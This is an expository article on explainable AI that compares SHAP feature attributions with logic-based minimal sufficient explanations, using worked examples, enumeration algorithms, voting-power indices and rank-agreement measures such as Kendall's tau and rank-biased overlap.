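# Agreement between SHAP rankings and logic-based minimal explanations

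## What do SHAP and minimal explanations each say about a prediction?

Machine-learning models usually return an output without a reason for it. When a bank's model rejects a loan application or a network monitor flags a connection as an attack, the people who must act on the output want to know which inputs were responsible. The field of explainable AI tries to tell them. Its best-known tool, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), gives each input a number for its share in the output. A smaller group of researchers uses automated logical reasoning to look for sets of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the remaining inputs take. Counting how often an input appears in those sets also measures its importance, so both approaches can rank the inputs of a single prediction. The two rankings sometimes differ, and researchers dispute what a mismatch shows.

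### Margin and decision

A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values and returns a class. A model of personal income might use education, marital status, occupation and weekly hours as features, and return either "under $50,000" or "$50,000 or more". The feature space is every combination of values the model accepts, even if no one has that combination. An instance is one point in that space and the class the model gives it. SHAP and minimal explanations both explain one instance at a time.

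Many classifiers compute a number, the margin, and compare it with a threshold to choose a class. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) gives a small example of an income model made of three decision trees, each of which contributes a weight. For a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works in sales for at most 40 hours a week, the weights are −0.1089, −0.2404 and −0.0580. Their sum, −0.4073, is below zero, so the model predicts an income under $50,000. If the margin is read as log odds, the chance of the higher income is about 40%. With a margin of −0.0010, that chance would be just under 50%, but the predicted class would be the same.

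SHAP, as people normally run it on tree models of this kind, explains the margin. The logical methods explain the class.

### SHAP scores

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. A game consists of n players and a function v that gives the worth of every subset of them. Player i receives

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

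where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. There is a friendlier description, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives alongside the formula. Bring the players into the room one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in worth on arrival. The Shapley value is a player's average credit over all the orders.

To apply this to a model, one has to say what a set of features is worth. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, chose the model's expected output once those features are known:

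v(S) = the average of f(X), over inputs X that match the instance on every feature in S

When no feature values are known, v is the model's average output, or base value, and when all are known, it is the actual output for the instance. The SHAP scores therefore add up exactly to the difference between the two, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two further properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires that an absent feature get a score of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs, the feature's score must not fall. This result supports using Shapley values once v has been chosen, but it doesn't justify the choice of v, and a different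 v gives different Shapley values that are also unique for that v.

A feature's SHAP score is positive if learning its value raised the expected output, on average over the orders, and negative if learning it lowered the output. In a linear model with independent features, the score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average value. A loan applicant with below-average savings therefore gets a negative score for savings even though savings has a positive weight. The signs refer to the model's output, whichever class it predicts. In the income example the margin is negative, so the features that supported the prediction are the ones with negative scores. Ranking features by SHAP score requires choosing between ordering them by signed value and ordering them by absolute size.

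A SHAP score of zero is the easiest to misread. A feature scores zero if it never changes the expected output, but also if its effects cancel. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, interpret zero as no contribution. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example of cancellation with two binary features. The model returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns 3/2 if x2 = 1 and −1/2 if x2 = 0. With all four inputs equally likely, the base value is 3/4. For the instance (1,1), the output is 1. If x1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4. If x2 comes first, it raises the expected output to 5/4, and x1 then lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. Each order counts for half, so x1 gets +1/8 − 1/8 = 0. The whole gap of 1/4 between the base value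 and the output goes to x2, even though x2 doesn't affect the output when x1 = 1.

Computing the formula directly means visiting every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles in polynomial time. We can find v(S) for one tree by walking down from the root. Where the tree splits on a feature in S, we follow the branch that the instance takes. Where it splits on a feature outside S, we follow both branches and average their results, weighting each by the share of training examples that went that way. TreeExplainer does this for all subsets at once by tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf. Its running time grows as TLD² for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. The direct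 method's running time includes a factor of 2 to the power of the number of features, and one of the paper's datasets has 333 features.

According to the SHAP documentation, TreeExplainer explains the raw output of the trees by default. For a two-class model built with XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, that output is the log-odds margin. The scores and the base value add up to this margin, so a user has to convert the total before comparing it with a probability. TreeExplainer can also be set to explain the probability instead. It can fill in unknown features from either the training counts stored in the trees or background data that the user supplies, and this choice can change the scores.

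### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

The logical approach also holds some features at the instance's values and lets the rest vary, but it takes no average. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if every point in feature space that matches the instance on those features gets the same class. In symbols, for an instance v with class c and a classifier κ, the set X is sufficient when

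for all x in feature space: if x(i) = v(i) for every i in X, then κ(x) = c

The full set of features is always sufficient but is of little use as an explanation. A minimal sufficient explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped. It is also called an abductive explanation (AXp), a prime-implicant explanation or a sufficient reason. A minimal explanation need not be the smallest, since the same prediction can have one with two features and another with five. *ExplAIner* (2026) reserves "minimum" for those with the fewest features. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so checking minimality only requires testing the removal of each feature in turn.

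In the income example, Yu and colleagues showed that there are exactly two minimal sufficient explanations. One consists of education and weekly hours, the other of education and marital status. If the man's education and hours are fixed, the largest margin that any combination of the other features can produce is 0.0770 − 0.0200 − 0.0580 = −0.0010. This is still negative, so the predicted class cannot change. A method that explains the margin has to account for the large move from −0.4073 to −0.0010. The logical method doesn't, because it only concerns whether the class changes.

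A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, describe minimal sufficient explanations as answers to "why this prediction?" and contrastive ones as answers to "why not another?". They prove that the full collection of either kind determines the other. Each minimal sufficient explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, meaning that it shares at least one feature with every one of them and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Each contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient explanations.

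The result is based on a theorem about fault diagnosis that Raymond Reiter proved in the 1980s. If a set S contains no feature from some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation can vary while S is held fixed. The prediction can then change, so S is not sufficient. If S contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the features outside S do not include a complete one. Varying them cannot change the class, so S is sufficient, and removing its unneeded features leaves a minimal sufficient explanation.

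A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation. By the same duality, a relevant feature also belongs to at least one contrastive explanation, and an irrelevant feature belongs to no explanation of either kind. Because relevance is yes or no, Yu and colleagues rank features by formal feature attribution (FFA), or recurrence, which they define as the share of a prediction's minimal sufficient explanations that contain the feature. In the income example, education has a recurrence of 100%, hours and marital status have 50% each, and all other features have 0%.

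A feature has a recurrence of 100%, meaning it is in every minimal sufficient explanation, exactly when changing it alone can flip the predicted class. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call such a feature necessary and show that a single check identifies it. The check holds every other feature fixed and tests whether varying this one can change the prediction. If it can, every sufficient set needs the feature. If it cannot, the other features form a sufficient set, which contains a minimal one without the feature. When a feature has more than two values, some changes to it may flip the class while others do not. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) points out that changing a contrastive set guarantees a different decision only if its features are given the right values. In the example, some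 other level of education would change the man's predicted class with nothing else about him different, but not necessarily every other level.

### One prediction, explained both ways

As an example, the classifier f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3) takes three binary features, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The instance is (1,1,1), and its prediction is 1. Because f outputs only 0 or 1, the margin and the class are the same here, so one table can be used for both methods.

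| Features held at 1 | Expected output v(S) | Sufficient for the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | no |
| x1 | 3/4 | no |
| x2 | 1/2 | no |
| x3 | 1/2 | no |
| x2, x3 | 1/2 | no |
| x1, x2 | 1 | yes, and minimal |
| x1, x3 | 1 | yes, and minimal |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | yes, not minimal |

A set is sufficient exactly when its expected output is 1, because an average of zeros and ones is 1 only if it contains no zeros. The logical method only checks whether each entry in the middle column is 1, so 3/8 and 3/4 both count as not guaranteeing the prediction, whereas SHAP uses the value of every entry.

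The minimal sufficient explanations are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, so recurrence is 100% for x1 and 50% each for x2 and x3. The contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2, x3}, because setting x1 to 0 flips the prediction on its own, while x2 and x3 have to change together to flip it. The sufficient explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, since any set that meets both {x1} and {x2, x3} must contain x1 and at least one of x2 and x3.

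The SHAP scores come from revealing the features in each of the six possible orders and recording how much the expected output rises at each step.

| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
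| Average | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The averages sum to 15/24, or 5/8, which is the difference between the base value of 3/8 and the output of 1. All three scores are positive, so ranking them by signed or absolute value gives the same order. SHAP and recurrence give the same ranking, with x1 first and x2 and x3 tied. The relative sizes of the scores differ, since x1 has twice the recurrence of x2 but five and a half times its SHAP score.

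The table also shows why SHAP averages over orders. An older heuristic, which Lundberg and colleagues attribute to Saabas, credits features only in the order in which a tree tests them. If the tree tests x1 and then x2, the instance reaches its leaf without a test of x3, and the credits are those in the top row. Feature x3 gets no credit, even though x2 and x3 are interchangeable in the function.

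### Three readings of a mismatch

The income example has the same logical pattern as this toy function, with education corresponding to x1, and hours and marital status to x2 and x3. But in the income example, SHAP's ranking disagrees with the minimal explanations. Yu and colleagues report that SHAP did not rank education as the most important feature and gave a non-zero score to the man's relationship status, which is irrelevant to the prediction. The pattern of minimal explanations alone therefore does not determine whether SHAP will agree with them.

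Mismatches also occur in applied work. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compared SHAP with a logic-based tool, VoTE-XAI, on models that detect attacks on mobile networks. VoTE-XAI tended to identify indicators specific to the attack, while SHAP more often highlighted generic network features.

One reading of low agreement is that SHAP misleads. Huang and Marques-Silva hold this view and show that, for some classifiers, even exact Shapley values, which have no sampling error, rank provably irrelevant features above relevant ones. Létoffé and colleagues support it with their two-feature model, in which x1 alone guarantees the output but has a SHAP score of zero, while the irrelevant x2 receives all of the attribution. If this reading is right, low agreement counts against SHAP, and the analyst should trust the logical ranking.

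Alternatively, the logical method may be too narrow. A sufficient set has to hold over the whole feature space, and Yu and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that this includes combinations of values that never appear in practice. If even one such input gets a different class, the explanation must include an extra feature to rule it out. These additions can also affect recurrence, which is computed from the sets. If so, a feature may rank high in the logical ranking because of inputs that never occur, and low agreement would not count against SHAP.

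The remaining possibility is that the two rankings measure different things and both are correct. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discusses a classifier that returns 1 if any of four binary features is 1, at the instance (0,0,0,1). Its only minimal sufficient explanation is {x4}, and Marques-Silva concludes that the other three features are "absolutely unimportant". If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the SHAP formula gives x4 a score of 15/64 and each of the others −11/192. The negative scores are also correct, because learning that x1 is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely when x4 is not yet known, though it makes no difference once x4 is known to be 1. Whether x1 counts as unimportant depends on whether the analyst wants to know which features changed the expected output or which were enough to guarantee the prediction.

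## How is a feature's recurrence across minimal explanations counted?

The income example had two minimal sufficient explanations, few enough to count by hand. Real models can have hundreds of thousands for a single prediction, and a program has to find them all before the percentages are exact. A small alert rule is enough to show how this works. It has five inputs, each 0 or 1, and it raises an alert when

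35x1 + 20x2 + 15(x3 + x4 + x5) ≥ 51

When all five inputs are 1, the sum is 100 and the alert fires. No weight is negative, so the sum is lowest when every freed input is 0. A set of inputs therefore guarantees the alert exactly when its weights add up to at least 51.

### Finding one explanation

The usual way to find a single minimal explanation is a deletion filter. It starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value, then frees the features one at a time. After freeing each feature, it checks whether the prediction still holds for every combination of values that the free features can take. If the prediction can change, the filter fixes that feature again. One pass is enough, because a feature that must stay fixed when many others are fixed must also stay fixed when fewer are.

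Suppose the filter runs from x1 to x5 on the alert rule. Freeing x1 leaves a weight of 65, so the filter drops x1. Freeing x2 as well would leave 45, and freeing any one of x3, x4 or x5 instead would leave 50, so the filter keeps all four. The result is {x2, x3, x4, x5}. If the filter runs from x5 to x1, it drops x5, x4 and x3 and returns {x1, x2}, with a weight of 55. Both sets are correct minimal explanations, but the first leaves out x1, the heaviest input in the rule.

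The same thing happens in trained models. *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) trains a malware detector on the permissions that Android apps request, and explains its classification of an app that requests all of them. A deletion filter returned five permissions, including installing shortcuts and reading device settings. A search for the smallest explanation returned two permissions that were not among those five, sending SMS messages and keeping the Wi-Fi awake.

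### Checking sufficiency in a tree ensemble

The deletion filter relies on an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a set of features is sufficient. For the alert rule, this check takes one addition. It is harder for a tree ensemble because the same feature can appear in several trees. The lowest-valued leaf of one tree may require a permission to be present while that of another requires it to be absent, so adding up the lowest values can give a total that no input produces.

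VoTE-XAI, the tool in the 5G comparison, handles this with abstract interpretation, a technique from compiler analysis that runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. Törnblom and colleagues illustrate it with a smaller malware detector that uses three trees and six permissions. For an app with all six permissions, the trees contribute 0.34, −0.14 and −0.17. These add up to a margin of 0.03, which is above zero, so the detector classifies the app as malware. The oracle must check whether the classification would stay the same if two permissions, "install packages" and "read contacts", could vary.

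1. With both permissions free, the first tree can return anything from −0.19 to 0.34, the second from −0.14 to 0.29 and the third from −0.17 to 0.11. The sum lies between about −0.5 and 0.7. This range includes both verdicts, so the oracle cannot decide yet.
2. The oracle picks the first tree and splits the inputs according to the leaf they reach. If the app can install packages, this tree gives exactly 0.34 and the sum is at least 0.03. Every such app is malware, so this part passes.
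3. If the app cannot install packages, the first tree gives −0.19 and the sum lies between −0.50 and 0.21. The oracle still cannot decide, so it splits again, using the second tree.
4. If the app can read contacts, the second and third trees give −0.14 and −0.17. The sum is −0.50 and the verdict is benign. The oracle has found a counterexample, so the four fixed permissions are not sufficient.

The ranges can be too wide, but they never leave out a possible output, so a pass or a fail at any stage is reliable. Once the oracle has split on every tree, each remaining part of the feature space reaches a single leaf per tree and the sum is exact. The procedure therefore always ends with a correct answer, although it may need many splits.

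Törnblom and colleagues' method took 81 seconds to compute one explanation per prediction for 21 sets of models with 50 trees and a maximum depth between 6 and 8. An earlier method based on MaxSAT, a general-purpose logic solver, took 56 hours. The team also tested a tool based on a different solver on shallower trees and found that two of its explanations were wrong, since XGBoost returned a different class for inputs that matched them. They suspect that the tool treated the model's numbers as exact reals, while XGBoost rounds them. A logical guarantee applies to the encoded copy of a model, so it holds for the original only if the copy matches it, including its rounding.

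### Finding all the explanations

Running the filter again in other orders would keep turning up the same explanations. Enumeration programs therefore record what they have found and use the duality between sufficient and contrastive explanations to look elsewhere. The standard algorithm is MARCO (Mapping Regions of Constraints). Yu and colleagues use a version that repeats these steps:

1. Choose a minimal set of features that shares a member with every sufficient explanation found so far and does not contain a known contrastive explanation. If there is none, stop.
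2. Free the features in this set and check whether the prediction can change.
3. If it can, record the set as a contrastive explanation.
4. If it cannot, the features that are still fixed are sufficient. Shrink them with a deletion filter and record the result. It must be new, because it lacks at least one member of every earlier explanation.

Here is the run on the alert rule if the program always picks the smallest available set, breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered one, and runs the deletion filter from x1 upwards.

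| Round | Inputs freed | Can the alert stop? | Explanation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | sufficient: {x2, x3, x4, x5} |
| 2 | x2 | no | sufficient: {x1, x4, x5} |
| 3 | x4 | no | sufficient: {x1, x3, x5} |
| 4 | x5 | no | sufficient: {x1, x3, x4} |
| 5–8 | x1 with each other input in turn | yes | contrastive: four pairs |
| 9 | x3, x4 | no | sufficient: {x1, x2} |
| 10–12 | x2 with two of x3, x4, x5 | yes | contrastive: three triples |

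No candidate is left after round 12, so the list is complete. It contains five minimal sufficient explanations and seven contrastive ones. Input x1 is in four of the five sufficient explanations, so its recurrence is 80%. Input x2 is in two (40%), and x3, x4 and x5 are in three each (60%).

MARCO can also use sufficient explanations as the candidates and produce contrastive ones as by-products. Yu and colleagues chose the reverse because it produces sufficient explanations early. At the start, the program has no information about which features matter, so most of its candidates fail, and in their version each failure yields a sufficient explanation.

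### The cost of an exact count

The number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. If a rule fires when at least 10 of 20 inputs are on, and all 20 are on, then each of the 184,756 possible groups of 10 inputs is a minimal explanation. Törnblom and colleagues ran MARCO with their oracle on models for the same 21 datasets and listed every minimal explanation for about 89% of the predictions, using 511 hours of processor time. For a model that used 50 features of the sonar dataset, the average prediction had about 168,000 explanations and the most extreme had 576,834. The remaining 11% of predictions probably have more explanations than the rest, so a study that keeps only predictions with exact counts will tend to leave out the complicated ones.

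Even deciding whether a feature's recurrence is above zero can be hard. It requires searching for a minimal explanation that contains the feature, and confirming each candidate requires a further search through the feature space for counterexamples. Problems with this nested form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Yu and colleagues place the question in this class, provided that checking sufficiency is in NP. For classifiers written as an OR of ANDs, they conclude that it is as hard as any problem in the class. They extend this hardness result to deciding whether recurrence exceeds a given threshold, for any threshold up to and including 100%, though at 100% the answer is always no. These results don't put an upper limit on the difficulty of computing the exact percentage, which requires counting explanations as well as finding one.

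*Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about enumeration by relating it to listing all the minimal contradictory parts of a logical formula. Some models, such as logistic regression, are much easier. Each feature in a logistic regression pushes the output in only one direction, so the worst case is obvious, as in the alert rule. Yu and colleagues computed exact recurrences for such models, with 13 and 16 features, in under a second per prediction.

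### Bias in partial counts

If the full list takes too long, one can stop MARCO early and compute recurrence from the explanations found so far, but these are not a random sample. In the run above, x1 has a recurrence of 0% after the first explanation. After four, x1, x3, x4 and x5 each have 75%, and x2 has 25%. MARCO finds the smallest explanation, {x1, x2}, last.

Part of the bias comes from the fixed deletion order. The filter tries to drop low-numbered features first, while many others are still fixed, so it is more likely to succeed with them. Inputs x3, x4 and x5 play identical roles in the rule, but x3 appears in only one of the first two explanations, while x4 and x5 appear in both. In a real dataset, a feature could rank higher because its column is further to the right.

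Shuffling the deletion order before each run treats identical features alike, but the filter still finds some explanations more often than others. The five inputs have 120 possible orders. If the filter starts from the full set, 48 of them lead to {x1, x2}, 24 lead to {x2, x3, x4, x5}, and 16 lead to each of the other three explanations. An analyst who ran the filter in many random orders and tallied every result would get about 80% for x1, 60% for x2 and 47% for each of the rest. The exact figures are 80%, 40% and 60%, so the tally would wrongly rank x2 above the three lighter inputs. MARCO avoids repeats, and its count becomes exact if it finishes, but until then the choice of candidates and the deletion order both affect the result.

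Yu and colleagues measured the error in partial counts by comparing them with exact counts for 100-pixel images of handwritten digits. For telling 1 from 3, recurrence was off by an average of about 6 percentage points per pixel after ten seconds and by under 3 points after twenty minutes. This is encouraging, though they leave open whether partial counts converge quickly in general. They had no exact counts for larger images, so they compared short runs with a two-hour run of the same method, which would not reveal a bias common to both. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* also uses partial counts for one of its three datasets, which has 478 features. Full enumeration took about 17 hours per attack class, so the comparison with SHAP used a one-hour limit.

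### Recurrence and related indices

Recurrence gives every explanation the same weight, whatever its size. One can object that a feature in an explanation of two features matters more than a feature in an explanation of ten. Yu and colleagues therefore also define a size-weighted form. If M is the set of all minimal sufficient explanations of a prediction, and M(i) is the set of those that contain feature i, plain recurrence is |M(i)| / |M| and the new measure is

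size-weighted recurrence(i) = (1 / |M|) × Σ 1/|X|, summed over the explanations X in M(i)

Both have precursors in the study of voting, where researchers ask how much power each party has in a parliament. A minimal sufficient explanation corresponds to a minimal winning coalition, a group of parties that has enough votes and would lose if any member left. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, took two power indices from this field and added a third index from research on causation:

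- The Holler-Packel index of a feature is |M(i)|, the number of explanations that contain it.
- The Deegan-Packel index is the sum of 1/|X| over those explanations.
- The Responsibility index is 1/|X| for the smallest of them, or zero if the feature is in none.

Recurrence is the Holler-Packel index divided by the number of explanations, and its size-weighted form is the Deegan-Packel index divided by the same number. Within one prediction, this division does not change the ranking of features. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the weighted and unweighted forms gave almost identical values once put on the same scale.

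Biradar and colleagues characterise each index by a set of axioms that no other index satisfies. All three indices satisfy symmetry, which means that renumbering the features does not change their scores, and the null-feature axiom, which gives irrelevant features a score of zero. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel also satisfy minimal monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the explanations containing a feature for one prediction include all those containing it for another, the feature's score for the first prediction must be at least as high. The two indices differ in what their scores must add up to, which is the number of explanations for Deegan-Packel and the combined size of all the explanations for Holler-Packel. The Holler-Packel axiom only restates the total that the index's scores already produce, so it gives little independent reason to prefer that index.

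The Responsibility index satisfies a different monotonicity axiom, under which a feature's score depends on the size of its smallest explanation. A feature must score 1 if its only explanation contains no other features. Under another axiom, contraction, if several relevant features are merged into one, the merged feature's score must not exceed the sum of their separate scores.

Biradar and colleagues also prove that no index whose scores always add up to 1 can satisfy symmetry, the null-feature axiom and minimal monotonicity together. Size-weighted recurrence adds up to 1, so it must break minimal monotonicity. Plain recurrence breaks it too. For example, a feature in two explanations has a recurrence of 100% if there are no others, but 20% if there are eight more without it. The axioms therefore support the raw counts, but they support the percentages only for ranking features within one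 prediction.

### Why a heavier feature can rank lower

In the alert rule, x2 has a weight of 20 and x3 a weight of 15, but x3 has the higher recurrence. The table compares the two features on the other measures, including the corrected SHAP score, which *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) proposes as a replacement for the usual one. The corrected score is a feature's Shapley value in a game where a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. It matches another voting index, the Shapley-Shubik index.

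| Measure | x1 (weight 35) | x2 (weight 20) | x3, x4, x5 (weight 15 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Size-weighted recurrence | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| Holler-Packel | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Corrected SHAP score | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.117 |

Recurrence, Holler-Packel and both size-weighted measures rank x2 last. Corrected SHAP scores follow the order of the weights, and so does Responsibility, except that it ties x1 and x2. If each input is on half the time, independently of the others, the ordinary SHAP scores for the weighted sum are 17.5, 10 and 7.5, which also follow the order of the weights. SHAP and recurrence can therefore rank features differently even when the rule only adds up five numbers.

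The disagreement comes from sets that are sufficient but not minimal. For example, {x1, x2, x3} has a weight of 70. Removing x2 would leave 50, one short of the threshold, so x2 is essential to the set. But x3 is not, so the set is not minimal and does not count towards any feature's recurrence. Feature x2 is essential in five sets, only two of which are minimal, while x3 is essential in three, all of them minimal. The corrected SHAP score credits a feature for every set in which it is essential, with a weight that depends on the set's size, so x2 gets credit for all five.

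Together, x1 and x2 form one short explanation. The three lighter inputs have to join x1 in pairs, which gives three more explanations. Recurrence therefore favours features that belong to an interchangeable group, since these can combine in more ways.

Voting theorists call this a failure of local monotonicity, the requirement that a voter with more votes should never have less power. The alert rule also describes a parliament of 100 seats in which five parties hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 seats and a bill needs 51 votes. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices both give the party with 20 seats less power than a party with 15. The Shapley-Shubik index cannot do this in a weighted vote, because whenever the smaller party's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one, the larger party's votes would too, so the larger party gets at least as much power. The axiom of minimal monotonicity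 does not prevent this failure, because it compares one feature across two predictions rather than two features within the same prediction.

The ranking also changes if one counts contrastive explanations instead. The alert rule has seven, with x1 and x2 in four each and the lighter inputs in three each, so x2 moves from last place to joint first. Létoffé and colleagues prove that corrected SHAP scores do not depend on this choice, as they stay the same if a set is instead worth 1 when freeing it can change the prediction. They also prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. For some families of Boolean circuits, the usual SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time, but computing the corrected ones is NP-hard.

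### Counts pooled over many predictions

All these measures describe a single prediction, but *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* pools the minimal explanations of all sampled alerts in an attack class and reports the percentage that contain a given feature. Each explanation has equal weight, so alerts with many explanations affect the result more than alerts with few. Calculating the percentage for each alert and then averaging would weight the alerts equally.

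A feature's average recurrence and its pooled count can differ greatly. Suppose one alert has 2 explanations that both contain a feature, and another has 198 that don't. The feature's average recurrence is 50%, but its pooled count is 2 of 200, or 1%. Such large differences in the number of explanations are realistic. In one of the models that Törnblom and colleagues studied, the number ranged from 17 for one prediction to 382,099 for another.

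A pooled percentage also does not show how a feature is spread over the alerts. In the 5G study, the rate of packets sent back to the source appears in 33.9% of the explanations for one class of flood attack. The feature might be in about a third of the explanations of every alert, or in all the explanations of a few alerts and none of the rest. A pooled figure of 100% is unambiguous, because the feature must then be in every explanation collected for every alert.

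## How can agreement between the two rankings be measured?

In the alert rule, SHAP and recurrence both rank x1 first, but SHAP ranks the three lighter inputs last, while recurrence ranks x2 last. The SHAP scores are 17.5 for x1, 10 for x2 and 7.5 for each of the three lighter inputs. The corresponding recurrences are 80%, 40% and 60%.

Common measures of agreement between the two rankings give values from 0.14 to 0.90, on scales where 1 is a perfect match. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they computed it.

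### Overlap among the top features

The simplest measure takes the k highest-ranked features from each list and counts how many the lists share. If A and B are the two sets,

top-k overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Jaccard similarity divides by the number of features that are in at least one of the sets:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Overlap and Jaccard similarity both range from 0 to 1, and neither depends on the order of features within the sets. Two top-5 lists that share three features have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.60, but a Jaccard similarity of 3/7, or 0.43.

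*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) calls top-k overlap "feature agreement" and adds three stricter measures, drawing on interviews with data scientists. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if both methods give it the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. These measures suit comparisons between SHAP and other methods with signed scores, but recurrence has no sign. One could treat every feature in a sufficient explanation as supporting the prediction. Sign agreement would then count the shared features that SHAP also scores as supporting it.

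The choice of k affects all these measures. Top-k overlap always reaches 1 when k equals the number of features. Rank agreement, however, can fall as k rises, as Krishna and colleagues found on a dataset about criminal defendants.

Ties can leave the top k undefined. In the alert rule, SHAP's top two are x1 and x2, but recurrence has x1 followed by a three-way tie for second place. Whichever of the three we pick, the lists share only x1, so the overlap is 1/2. With k = 3, the cut-off falls inside the tie in both lists, so the overlap is 1/3 or 2/3, depending on which tied inputs we pick for each list.

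### Order across all the features

Kendall's tau compares the rankings one pair of features at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature higher, and discordant if they put different ones higher. The version called tau-b adjusts for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

Here C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, P is the number of pairs not tied in the SHAP ranking, and Q is the number not tied in the recurrence ranking. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

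The five inputs of the alert rule form ten pairs. Input x1 ranks above the other four in both lists, so C = 4. Input x2 ranks above the three lighter inputs under SHAP but below them under recurrence, so D = 3. The three pairs among the lighter inputs tie in both lists, which leaves P = Q = 7. Tau-b is therefore 1/7, or about 0.14.

Krishna and colleagues use two other measures of this kind. Spearman's rank correlation compares the features' positions, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Their formula for pairwise rank agreement only checks whether the first feature of a pair is more important, so it treats a tie as "less important". If only one method ties the pair, whether the pair counts as agreement depends on which feature comes first in the data.

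Corsi and Urbano (2024) point out in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that tau-b is undefined when one ranking ties every feature. This can happen when features are ranked by recurrence. For example, if a rule fires when at least 10 of 20 inputs are on, and all 20 are on, every input has a recurrence of 50%. Researchers who average tau-b over predictions have to drop such cases or assign them a value.

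Irrelevant features cause a less obvious problem, because they all tie at a recurrence of zero. Suppose a model has 92 features, of which 10 are relevant and have different recurrences. SHAP ranks those 10 first, in the right order, and gives small but different scores to the other 82. There are no discordant pairs, and C and Q are both 865. But P is 4,186, so tau-b is only 0.45. It falls below 1 only because SHAP orders the 82 irrelevant features, which are tied in recurrence.

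### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) for incomplete lists such as search results. It is a weighted average of the overlap at every depth:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d), summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

A(d) is the top-d overlap, and p is a number between 0 and 1 called the persistence. If p is 0.5, the first depth has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. As *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) explains, only the first item counts when p approaches 0, and the weights become nearly equal when p approaches 1. The persistence can be read as the probability that a reader going down the list continues to the next item. Corsi and Urbano use values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, for readers who look at 5, 10 and 20 items on average. Létoffé and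 colleagues use 0.5, which corresponds to two items, because people can only take in a few features.

The sum is infinite, so people stop at some depth k. The result then cannot exceed 1 − p^k, even for identical lists. Létoffé and colleagues stop at depth 5, which gives a ceiling of 0.97, also the highest value they report. With a persistence of 0.9, the ceiling at depth 5 would be 0.41. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a paper on measuring visibility in AI search, calls the truncated sum a conservative lower bound, since overlap further down could only raise it. The usual alternative is to assume that the overlap at the cut-off stays the same at all greater depths.

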